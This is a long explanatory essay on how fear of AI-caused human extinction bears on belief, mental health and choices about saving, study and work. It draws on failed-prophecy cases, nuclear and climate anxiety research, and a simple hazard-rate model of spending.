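This measures belief better than a survey because a false answer can cost people money. A follower who privately doubted Camping could tell a pollster that he was certain and lose nothing, but pretending to the economists meant giving up as much as $495. Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people want, in the spirit of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is a sensible wager because the possible reward is so great. People may hold a belief partly for the comfort or company it brings. If so, some of them should stop acting on it when it becomes expensive, but Camping's followers did not change their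 answers as the amount of money at stake rose.

The experiment was small, and its subjects were unusually committed. A believer might refuse the $500 out of loyalty, since betting against their salvation could feel like a betrayal, and a larger sum might have revealed more doubt. Still, it is hard to explain the result as empty talk.

The following year, far more people said the world would end than acted as if they believed it. In an Ipsos poll, about one in ten people across 21 countries agreed that the Maya calendar marked the end of the world in December 2012. If they had all believed this as firmly as Camping's followers believed him, hundreds of millions of people would have expected to die before Christmas. Some bought survival supplies, but there was no rush of bank withdrawals or wave of resignations. In September 2026, 17% of Americans told pollsters that AI was almost certain to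 destroy humanity. Their answers alone can't show whether they are more like Camping's followers or the people who agreed about the Maya calendar.

Economists could not simply repeat the Camping experiment with AI. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should want $5.56 in ten years instead of $5 now, to make up for the chance of never receiving it. But at an interest rate of 3%, someone with no fear of AI would want $6.72. The fear affects the choice less than ordinary differences in patience between people do. This is also one reason the effect of nuclear fear is so hard to find in savings data.

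People who are much more worried can bet on their forecasts. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Taking the money fits his forecast, but someone without that forecast might also take it, because the bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and many people borrow on worse terms.

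### When the flood did not come

*When Prophecy Fails*, published in 1956 by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of how people live with the results of acting on a failed forecast of doom. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before. Her followers practised a password, prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed the metal from their clothes. One of them, a doctor named Charles Laughead, promoted the prophecy so insistently that he lost his job at Michigan State's health centre.

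The psychologists joined the group while pretending to believe. In their account, the members had shunned publicity and made little effort to recruit anyone before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members became more convinced than before and eagerly told the newspapers. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's actions. People who have given up a lot for a belief can relieve the discomfort by finding a reason to keep it, and winning converts helps to reassure them. The psychologists suggested that early Christianity might have spread for the same reason.

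In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, some of them from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and concluded that its central claims were false and that the authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Since the spring, Martin's messages had told her to spread the news. Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book claims that apparently none of them printed his announcement, but a magazine did so in September. He and other members also spent a long session persuading five visiting boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

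*When Prophecy Fails* also applies different standards to similar events. When a man selling cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, but the book describes this period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December, after a first saucer had failed to appear, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of energetic recruiting.

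Another problem is that the researchers changed the group they were observing. They and their paid observers made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. One observer invented a dream about a flood and pretended to receive messages from space. Riecken became "Brother Henry", whom Martin called God's favourite son. On the night the saucers failed to come, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy was wrong, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his wavering faith. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not risk doubting, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin began to write the Christmas message.

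The belief didn't last long after that. The group broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had risen. Martin kept channelling messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled.

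Kelly has stronger evidence about the recruiting and the manipulation than about what the members privately believed. He found no record of the Laugheads recanting, and people can stop mentioning an embarrassing prediction without giving it up. Laughead's remark about spirits looks like the kind of reinterpretation Festinger's theory predicts. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened afterwards. Gulyas also doubted that flaws in Festinger's study do much to undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have since tested in many laboratory experiments.

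But the recruiting drive, the book's most surprising finding, has not reappeared in other groups. Researchers looked for one in a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s and did not find it. A Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and Jehovah's Witnesses became less active in seeking converts after their predicted dates failed. Kelly argues that scholars who concluded that such groups usually survive had a biased sample, because groups that have fallen apart are harder to find and study.

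Believers seem to drop a specific prediction fairly soon after it fails, but they often keep the wider outlook that made it plausible. Forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely name a day, so they can't fail as clearly as Martin's did. Someone who expected the end by 2027 can move the date to 2030, sometimes for good reasons. Losses from acting on a forecast can be harder to reverse than the belief. Laughead lost his job, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter while it considered whether he was sane.

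### People who expect AI to end the world

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not save for retirement because he does not expect the world to last that long. Soares is near the extreme even among people who worry about AI, and he campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, so the remark is also part of his argument.

People who discuss AI risk on internet forums describe a wider range of choices. In 2022 an alignment researcher told an acquaintance that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension. In early 2024, after Google and OpenAI had announced impressive new systems, one Australian regretted putting any money into a retirement fund. A doctoral student in London who expected AI to kill him gave up his degree and felt much better, though his forecast stayed the same. Others said they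 were still paying into their pensions.

Some people change their work more readily than their savings. One man who put the chance of catastrophe at about 20% wondered on and off whether his pension was a waste of money, but the change he describes making was organising events on how governments should handle AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity than a forum post, because he left before any of his shares had vested. Evan Hubinger gives similar odds of extinction and stayed at the company. How likely each man thinks extinction is can't be inferred from their choices, since they may just disagree about where they can do the most good.

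In early 2020, a reader of these circles' forums acted on warnings about the new virus in China by storing crates of tinned soup in his bedroom. His housemates rolled their eyes, and a British government economist was assuring colleagues that the virus was mostly media hype. The reader was right about the pandemic, and if he had been wrong, he would have lost little because he could still have eaten the soup. But someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI may not find out for thirty years whether it was a mistake, and by then it will be hard to put right.

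These stories can't show how common such behaviour is. People who have changed their pension contributions, or are thinking of it, are more likely to post about them than people who keep paying as usual. The forums also attract people who already take the danger seriously, and many of them know one another. If everyone in an office takes the minimum pension, they may have copied one colleague.

A decision not to save is also ambiguous. Many people in their twenties save little for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Others expect AI to make everyone so rich that they will not need a pension, so they make the same choice as people who expect extinction.

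As of early December 2026, no published survey or financial data appears to show whether fear of extinction has changed how much the wider public saves, studies or spends. The polls that autumn measured how worried people were. Researchers could find out by asking the same people every year about both AI and their pension contributions. National totals would be less useful, because extra saving by people who fear for their jobs could cancel out reduced saving by people who fear extinction.

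## What does the prospect do to people's mental health?

Worry about AI is now common. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 American adults, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026). Ordinary worry about what may go wrong usually fades when something else needs attention, and it can be useful, for example if it prompts someone to learn a new skill.

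Existential dread is distress at the thought that one's life, or everyone's, may end or be pointless. It can be intense without making a person ill. Clinical anxiety is fear or worry that persists, is hard to control and interferes with sleep, work or relationships. It may be about something as minor as a phone call.

Reports about AI often blur different fears together, partly because people use "existential" loosely. Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist near San Francisco, spoke of existential terror when she learned that companies could copy her face and voice well enough to fool even her. She was talking about losing control of her identity, not about human extinction.

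### When worry about a real danger becomes a disorder

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review written for psychiatrists, describes fear of AI as a stress response that can set off or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in vulnerable people. The fear is not itself a diagnosis, and the nearest one is often generalised anxiety disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual reserves this for people who worry about several things on most days for at least six months, find the worry hard to control, and have symptoms such as muscle tension or poor sleep. The worry must also be excessive, meaning out of proportion to how likely or how bad the feared event is, and must cause serious distress or interfere with daily life.

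That last test works for a fear of flying, but it is inconclusive for a fear of extinction because informed estimates of the risk differ widely. A psychiatrist can hardly treat a patient's 10% estimate as a symptom when the head of alignment science at Anthropic gives a similar one.

Clinicians can still assess how the worry affects a person. Jo suggests checking whether patients avoid work or other people, whether they sleep, whether they have suicidal thoughts, and whether they can still tell a well-founded concern from a fixed, unrealistic belief. The answers don't depend on how dangerous AI is. A cancer patient may be right about her prognosis and still need treatment for panic attacks, but someone who thinks extinction is likely and still works, sleeps and enjoys her friends has no disorder, even if her forecast is wrong.

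### How much illness fear of AI has caused

The most alarming figures come from Saudi Arabia. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* that 96% of their 300 participants feared death, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness. They warned of a potential "psychological pandemic". They gathered the answers in late 2023 through an English-language online form shared on social media.

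The form used an existing scale of 13 yes-or-no statements about general existential anxiety, such as "I often feel anxious because I feel condemned". To adapt it to AI, the researchers added "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement and changed nothing else. Someone who often thinks about death could easily overlook the added words and answer yes. No statement mentions human extinction. The researchers also did not give the original statements to a comparison group, so it is unclear how much anxiety these people would have reported without any mention of AI.

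One comparison within the sample suggests that AI made little difference. The 143 people who said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT scored an average of 8.62 out of 13, compared with 8.65 for those who had tried it.

The scoring also pushed the rates up. The scale has two statements about death, and 90% of respondents gave an anxious answer to one and 62% to the other. The researchers could only have reached 96% by counting everyone who gave at least one anxious answer. Their totals imply that 56% gave anxious answers to both. At least 86 people agreed both that thoughts of death made them anxious and that they were not anxious about death. Also, 82% rejected the statement "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe of a sample that excluded anyone with a history of mental illness. Many respondents probably misread the statements or rushed through them.

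The evidence in Jo's review is not much firmer. It cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. But that survey measured the strain of using technology, which people can feel without fearing the future.

In autumn 2026, some therapists reported that clients were worried about AI. Candice Thompson, whose Silicon Valley clients mostly work in technology, said she had "never seen an existential threat like this", according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, which draws on a New York Times article. Another therapist, Rachel Wood, asked psychologists at an Oregon workshop whether clients raised existential worries about AI, and about half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic version of the Times article. Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety in Minnesota, told CBS News that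 they were seeing more clients with such worries (*How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026).

A therapist with forty clients would have said yes at Wood's workshop even if only one client had mentioned the subject. The same problem affects a Royal College of Psychiatrists survey, cited in *Children and youth in the climate crisis*, which found that 57% of child psychiatrists had seen young people distressed about the environment. Journalists also look for therapists who have noticed something new. Much of what clients describe is not fear of extinction. Justin Matthews attributed a lot of it to the job market. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, has some clients who are enthusiastic about AI and others who are software engineers and miss writing code because it was the most interesting part of their work.

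A few cases do involve fear of the end of the world. Emma Basto, a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire, thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest doomsday forecasts and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She already had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and she felt that she would somehow be safe if she kept thinking. Her case shows how the forecasts can worsen an existing illness, but not whether they make healthy people ill.

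Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, says that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. The company reported this figure in an article it wrote, which Boston 25 News published, and did not explain how it chose the people it asked. Even if the figure is right, it could include people who are merely annoyed by chatbots. No published study appears to show how many people have become clinically anxious because they fear that AI will cause human extinction.

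### Children who expected a nuclear war

Researchers have studied fear of nuclear war for much longer than fear of advanced AI. Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three American cities and found a good deal of fear and pessimism. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) acknowledged that they had not sampled systematically. They had also asked only about nuclear matters, so the students knew which fear the researchers were studying.

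Later researchers tried to hide their interest in nuclear war. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor listed it among twenty possible worries for 913 Californian students, who ranked it third, after a parent's death and bad grades. When another team asked 356 students around Chicago an open question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. But prompting can't explain all of the fear. When a Finnish team asked 6,851 young people to name their three greatest fears, 81% named war.

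The best American samples came from yearly surveys of more than 16,000 students in their last year of school. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. By then over a third of all the students agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetimes. Most also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

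Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought his colleagues were finding what they wanted to find. He interviewed about a hundred children 25 to 30 times each, according to The Harvard Crimson (1984), and concluded that nuclear war mainly worried well-off families. Black children in a poor part of Boston talked to him about drugs and a future without work. Beardslee replied that Coles had not said how he chose the children. The yearly survey results also conflicted with Coles's conclusion, since 46% of black students expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white students.

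None of these researchers had shown that the threat made children mentally ill. Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no one had demonstrated serious psychological illness from it, and that no one had tried to do so in a large study. In California, the most worried students scored better on self-esteem and adjustment. They had talked to their parents about nuclear war more often than other students, and were more hopeful that it could be prevented.

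### Ten thousand young people and the climate

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 75% thought the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

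The survey company told people how long the survey was but not what it was about, so they can't have chosen to take it because of an interest in the climate. But they came from volunteer panels, and the researchers wrote new questions instead of using an established test. People who said a feeling harmed their daily life could have meant anything from a spoiled evening to weeks of missed school. Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the survey, though it had no part in the analysis.

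Caroline Hickman, the lead researcher, called this anxiety "a sign of mental health" in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2021). She meant that it is an appropriate response to the facts. But it can still do harm, and nearly half of these young people said it harmed their daily lives.

### Does the fear cause the illness?

*Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and found that those who feared nuclear war more were more likely to have symptoms of depression. Fear may have made them depressed, or they may have been afraid because they were already depressed, since depression makes the future look darker. Something else, such as losing a job, could also have caused both.

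Following people over time helps to separate these explanations. In the six weeks before the Gulf War of 1991, a Finnish team asked teenagers how often they feared nuclear war, and in 1995 it tested them for common mental disorders. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) reports that 42% of those who had felt this fear at least weekly scored above the test's threshold, compared with 24% of those who had never felt it. The weekly group's odds were still about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for the teenagers' general anxiety. Despite the paper's causal title, the researchers concluded that the fear might be a cause or only a sign of some deeper vulnerability.

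In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) followed 323 young adults for a year. They found that distress about the climate was associated with increasing depression and stress, but not with anxiety or worse sleep. Participants who were more depressed and stressed at the start were also more distressed about the climate at that point. Low mood may therefore make a threat harder to put aside, and the threat may then worsen the mood. If fear of AI works in the same way, it will do the most harm to people who are already unwell.

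### Do reminders of death change people's views?

Some psychologists think the prospect of death affects people even when they feel no anxiety. In the 1980s Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people manage the terror of knowing they will die by belonging to a culture that will outlast them and living up to its values. If so, a reminder of death should make people hold more firmly to their worldview and turn against anyone who challenges it.

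In an experiment published in 1989, 22 Arizona judges set bail in an invented prostitution case. Those who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. In one published in 1994, American students who had written about their death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticized it. By 2010 reviewers had counted 277 such experiments, with a fairly large average effect.

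Then a project called Many Labs 4 repeated the 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in the final analysis. Some laboratories followed advice from the theory's founders and others designed their own versions, but the effect did not appear in either group. Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and said the effect appeared in some of the data when they excluded those laboratories. Another team tried many rules for whom to include and found mostly evidence against an effect.

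The 277 earlier experiments don't outweigh this failure, because journals are more likely to publish positive results and small experiments produce some by chance. There may be an effect under conditions that nobody has identified, but the theory is too weak a basis for claiming that talk of extinction makes people dogmatic. The theory is also suspect because it can be used to explain both belief in an AI apocalypse and denial of one as products of the fear of death. In addition, the classic experiments concerned a person's own death, which their culture would survive. Extinction would end the culture as well, so even a successful replication wouldn't show how people respond to the prospect of extinction. Psychologists knew before these experiments that many people fear death and that many find comfort in their values and in one another.

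### What helps, and how good the evidence is

Jo found few studies that tested any treatment for AI anxiety, and no published trial appears to address fear of extinction. Therapists' advice comes from treating other fears, and some of it applies to AI anxiety better than the rest.

Cognitive behavioural therapy, which has strong support as a treatment for anxiety disorders, teaches patients to examine frightening thoughts and replace those that the evidence doesn't support. Jo suggests replacing "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that AI may take over some tasks while human judgement still matters. This is harder to do with the fear of extinction, because the therapist doesn't know the right probability either. Jo also recommends that patients gradually start using AI tools, so they can compare what happens with what they feared. That may help someone who is afraid of the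 tools, but a month of using a chatbot without trouble is almost no evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

Learning to tolerate uncertainty is better suited to a threat that is hard to test. People who can't bear not knowing tend to look for another forecast or more reassurance, but the relief soon wears off. In treatment, they practise leaving the question open, for instance by going to bed without checking the news, and find they can stand it. Trials support this approach for generalised anxiety disorder. Basto's therapist did something similar by reminding her that some things were outside her control.

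Acceptance and commitment therapy also does not involve arguing about how likely the feared outcome is. Patients learn to label their thoughts as thoughts, so that "I will fail because of AI" becomes "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI". They then choose something they value, such as seeing a friend, and do it while still anxious. In trials for other kinds of anxiety, this therapy has generally worked better than no treatment and about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy.

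Most therapists recommend limiting exposure to news. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, people who took in six or more hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the scene. But distressed people may also seek out more coverage, and *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that Czech students' fear was only weakly related to how often they followed the war. Still, people lose little by cutting down, because a day's headlines rarely change what anyone should believe about the next ten years. Jo's version of the advice is to pick a few reliable sources, limit the time spent on them and avoid them before bed.

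Jo also recommends spending time with other people, since good relationships protect against many kinds of stress. About half of the Californian students had never discussed nuclear war with their parents, and Beardslee thought young people should not have to face such fears alone. Company is less likely to help if friends keep going over the same forecasts.

Therapists often suggest taking action, but there is little evidence that it works as a treatment. *Children's Coping in Disasters* notes that research on coping with climate anxiety, whether by acting, playing down the threat or finding hope, consists mostly of interviews. In one interview study, *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety. Activism may have kept the danger on their minds, or anxiety may have made them activists.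 Either way, people who campaign to feel calmer may be disappointed, though they may have other good reasons to campaign.

For moments of panic, Jenny Matthews suggests that people name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste, which draws their attention back to the present. Anyone with suicidal thoughts needs urgent help, whatever the cause.

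### Is this a job for therapists at all?

If AI companies are putting everyone at risk, it can seem wrong to respond by sending frightened people to therapy, which does nothing to reduce the risk. Hickman and colleagues found that young people were more distressed if they thought governments were failing to act on the climate. In *‘There’s no helpline’*, organisations that work with a youth mental health service likewise linked hopelessness to government inaction and to young people's feeling that nobody listened. Some of Jo's advice is open to the criticism that it treats only the fear. For example, Jo suggests teaching patients to see AI as a tool they can manage rather than an uncontrollable threat, which takes a side in a dispute that psychiatrists have no special ability to settle. On jobs, though, Jo accepts that individual therapy may not be enough and that employers should offer retraining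 and support.

The criticism is a good reason to demand better policy, but people still need treatment, because laws take years and someone who can't sleep needs help this week. A therapist doesn't have to persuade anyone that the danger is small, and recovering from anxiety doesn't stop people from being politically active. Basto, for example, uses an app to ask her elected representatives for stronger safeguards on AI.

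Therapists can also push their politics by treating a lack of fear as a problem. In the 1980s, some psychiatrists who campaigned against nuclear weapons said that people who seemed unafraid were in denial. Coles objected that this made calm people sound psychologically deficient when they might have had other things to worry about. Therapists today have no better grounds for saying that a client who isn't troubled by AI is in denial.

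## How much should the risk change saving, study and work?

A woman of forty pays into a pension because she expects to live long enough to draw it. If AI might kill her and everyone else first, the pension is worth less to her today. Economists have a standard way to work out how much less, and it also applies to a degree or a job.

### From a forecast to a spending plan

The first step is to convert a forecast covering several years into a hazard rate, or yearly risk. Dividing a ten-year risk by ten is nearly right when the risk is small, but gives too low a rate when the risk is large, because only people who survive one year face the next year's danger. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years leaves a 90% chance of survival, so e^(−10h) = 0.9 and h is about 1.05% a year. For a 50%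 chance of extinction within ten years, h is about 6.9% a year.

People also discount the future for other reasons, such as impatience. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−0.02t) times what it would be worth now. The person must also survive to enjoy it, and the chance of that is e^(−ht), where h is the hazard rate. The product is e^(−(0.02 + h)t), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. A 10% risk per decade is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, which has the same effect on a plan as raising the discount rate from 2% to about 3.05%. An American of about sixty has a similar chance of dying within a year from ordinary causes, and most people of that age still plan ahead.

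To turn a discount rate into a spending plan, economists must assume something about how satisfaction rises with spending. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to someone who spends half as much.

Under this assumption, the best plan divides lifetime wealth (savings plus the present value of future earnings) among the years in proportion to how much each year counts after discounting. Let r be the discount rate plus the hazard rate. Over forty years the weights sum to (1 − e^(−40r))/r, and the first year's weight is close to 1, so the share of wealth to spend in the first year is about r/(1 − e^(−40r)). The interest rate does not affect this share. A higher interest rate makes saving more rewarding but also lets people reach the same goal with less saving, and with logarithmic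 utility the two effects cancel.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Hazard rate per year | Share of lifetime wealth to spend in the first year | Share to keep for the last ten of the forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 4.3% | 15% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 9.2% | 4% |

If the extinction risk is 10% a decade, roughly what Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon described, the woman should spend about a fifth more this year than she would with no risk. If she reaches seventy, she will have about a sixth less for her last ten years. At 50% a decade, she should spend two and a half times as much as with no risk. She would have a one in eight chance of reaching seventy, and if she did, she would have less than a quarter of the money she would otherwise have had.

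A modest rise in spending can still mean a large cut in saving, because saving is what remains after spending. Suppose the woman has no savings yet, will earn a steady income until she is sixty-five, and can get 2% interest above inflation. With no extinction risk, she should save about 29% of her income. At a risk of 10% a decade, she should save about 15%, which is still more than many households manage. At the risk implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, about 0.07% a year, her saving should fall by less than one percentage point. At 50% a decade, she should spend 1.8 times her income, but no bank would lend her the difference for long.

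A moderate risk justifies saving less for a pension, and only a very high risk justifies saving nothing. Saving still makes sense whether the risk is 0.07% or 1% a year, so a person doesn't need to choose between those estimates to decide to keep saving.

### When the danger is close and brief

The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, but many of the people who worry most expect it to vary. Paul Christiano's warning was about the next three years. Perhaps the danger is greatest while companies are building the first superintelligence, and anyone who survives that period can expect an ordinary lifespan or a longer one.

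Treating a brief danger as a permanent one leads to large errors. If Christiano's 15% chance of a loss of control within three years were instead a chance of extinction, and the same risk recurred every three years, the chance of surviving forty years would be only 11%. If the danger ended after the first three years, the chance would be 85%.

Spending should then rise by less. If the woman faces a 10% chance of extinction in the next three years and none afterwards, she should spend 4.0% of her lifetime wealth in the first year. If the chance is 50%, she should spend 6.9%, nearly twice what she would spend with no risk. She would have to cut back once the danger had passed. Three years of higher spending would leave her only about 5% poorer for the rest of her life, so she can afford some expensive holidays, but she still needs her pension.

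That works only if she does cut back. Someone who decides every January that the next three years are the dangerous ones will overspend for decades, and the losses will add up. If she expects the danger to begin only in ten years, it gives her no reason to avoid anything that will benefit her before then.

### Long degrees

A degree costs money and lost pay at first and brings higher earnings later, so extinction risk affects it in the same way as a pension. A six-year course might bring benefits over the following 34 years that are worth twice its costs at a discount rate of 2%. With a 10% extinction risk per decade, the benefits would still be worth about 1.7 times the costs. With a 50% risk per decade, they would be worth only 0.7 times the costs, and the course would no longer make financial sense.

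If there is no extinction risk but AI takes over the graduate's profession nine years after the course ends, the benefits again come to about 0.7 times the costs. Automation that early is about as bad for a student's finances as a 50% chance of extinction every decade, and far more people expect early automation than expect that much extinction risk.

Choosing a shorter course offers limited protection, because most of the rewards are still far away. If a two-year course would also return twice its costs, spread over the rest of the forty years, a 50% risk per decade cuts its expected return to about 0.8 times its costs. For a student worried about this risk, how soon a qualification pays for itself matters more than how long it takes. Similarly, a law firm that pays juniors modestly but partners very well is a worse prospect for someone who doubts that the firm will exist in fifteen years.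 None of this applies to people who study because they enjoy it.

### Planning for several futures

Extinction is only one outcome that could upset a plan. Life may go on much as now, AI may make most people rich, or it may take people's jobs without making them rich. It may also speed up medical research so much that people live far longer. A plan that suits one of these futures can suit another poorly.

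| Choice | Life much as now | Widespread wealth | Job loss | Much longer life | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a pension | Needed | Matters less | Valuable if the saver can reach the money | Has to last longer | Wasted |
| Long degree | Usually pays | Extra pay matters less | May be wasted | More years to use it, or to retrain | Wasted if the end comes soon |
| Fixed-rate mortgage | Predictable housing costs | Easy to repay | Could cost the owner the home | Little change | Owner has used the home and never repays the loan |
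| Looking after health | Pays | Pays | Helps with finding other work | Pays most | Better years until then |
| Fulfilling postponed wishes now | Uses some savings | Could have waited | Uses money needed later | Could have waited | Only chance |

One rule of thumb from internet forums is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement and save that percentage of the normal amount. Someone who puts the chance at 60% would save 60% as much as usual. The rule treats money as useless in every future that AI transforms, but people who lost their jobs to AI would need their savings more.

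Suppose the remaining 40% consists of a 15% chance of becoming five times richer, a 15% chance of losing a job and living on half as much, and a 10% chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, a saved dollar is worth a fifth of its normal value to someone who becomes rich, twice its normal value to someone who loses a job, and nothing after extinction. On average it is worth 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.30 + 0, or 93% of its normal value. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a fairly small chance of hardship can offset most of the reason to save less.

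The risks of extinction and job loss are both reasons to have money available early. A pension that opens at 60 is no use to someone who dies at 50 and little use to someone who loses work at 45. In Britain, people generally can't draw a private pension before 55, and the age will rise to 57 in 2028. A person worried about AI might therefore save as much as before but keep more of it in ordinary accounts, at least after putting enough into their pension to get the full employer match.

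Reversible choices are more valuable when people expect to learn something important soon. By 2030 a student may know much better whether AI does the work of radiologists, so a course that awards a useful qualification after two years is better than an otherwise equal one that awards nothing until the sixth. Renting has the same advantage over buying. But flexibility usually has drawbacks. The rent may be higher than the mortgage payment, and someone who keeps every option open never gets the benefits of settling on one.

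### What the advisers disagree about

Writers who take AI risk seriously have published a lot of practical advice. They disagree more about what money will be worth if people survive than about extinction.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told people to save for retirement nearly as much as they otherwise would. He thought that a human-level AI built fairly soon would very likely destroy everything people value. But he argued that a normal future could still happen, and that people who are unprepared for one feel the strain long before it arrives. He added that people find it harder to admit a mistake once they have staked their finances on a forecast. He advised doing the most important things on a wish list early, but thought that living as if there were no tomorrow would be fun for a month and feel empty after a year. He offered no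 data for this last claim and allowed that people differ.

Mowshowitz also explained why few pessimists run up large debts. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and intends to repay it if the world still exists must start preparing now, so the loan adds little to what they can spend. Anyone who doesn't plan to repay must be very sure of when the world will end, because even a person certain that AI will kill everyone by 2050 could easily be alive when the loan falls due. Mowshowitz made an exception for mortgages, which offer long loans at fixed rates, but warned that a house ties its owner to one place.

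Money in American retirement accounts is easier to withdraw early than it looks. Mowshowitz pointed out that savers can usually do so by paying income tax and a 10% penalty, and that after some years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. If an employer matches each dollar saved, a worker who withdraws both dollars keeps $1.80 after the penalty and before income tax, compared with $1 of ordinary pay. Some employers' plans restrict withdrawals by current staff, so workers would need to check the rules first.

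John-Clark Levin, who studies the path to superhuman AI, is much keener on spending. His *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* is for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade. He defines AGI as AI that equals educated humans at every measurable mental task, and he puts the chance of it arriving before 2030 at more than 50%. His first suggestion is to take the family trip to Italy now. He argues that the cost will seem trivial by 2040 if AI goes well, and that there may be nobody left to travel if it goes badly. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050, though he warns against maxing out credit cards.

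This argument leaves out the possibility that AI turns out well but the traveller ends up badly off. A commenter raised this objection and urged readers to build up capital before their labour loses its value. Levin replied that most people don't have time to save enough to live on for life, though he endorsed an emergency fund. He added that people will need less money as goods become abundant, and that governments may change the rules in ways that make capital less useful.

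Levin is right that few people can save a lifetime's income in ten years, but someone who saves a fifth of their income for a decade can cover two and a half years of spending, even without interest. That could pay for retraining or a move. The cheap abundance he expects also depends on who owns the machines and whom governments tax. The same commenter noted that countries without large AI companies would have less to share out, and that land and rent may stay expensive when other things become cheap.

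In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects wages to collapse eventually and advises building up large savings before they do. He suggests that long-term debt at a fixed rate could pay off in an AI boom, and even that people seek citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. Anyone who borrows this way would need savings to cover the repayments, because wages might collapse before the borrower gains from the boom.

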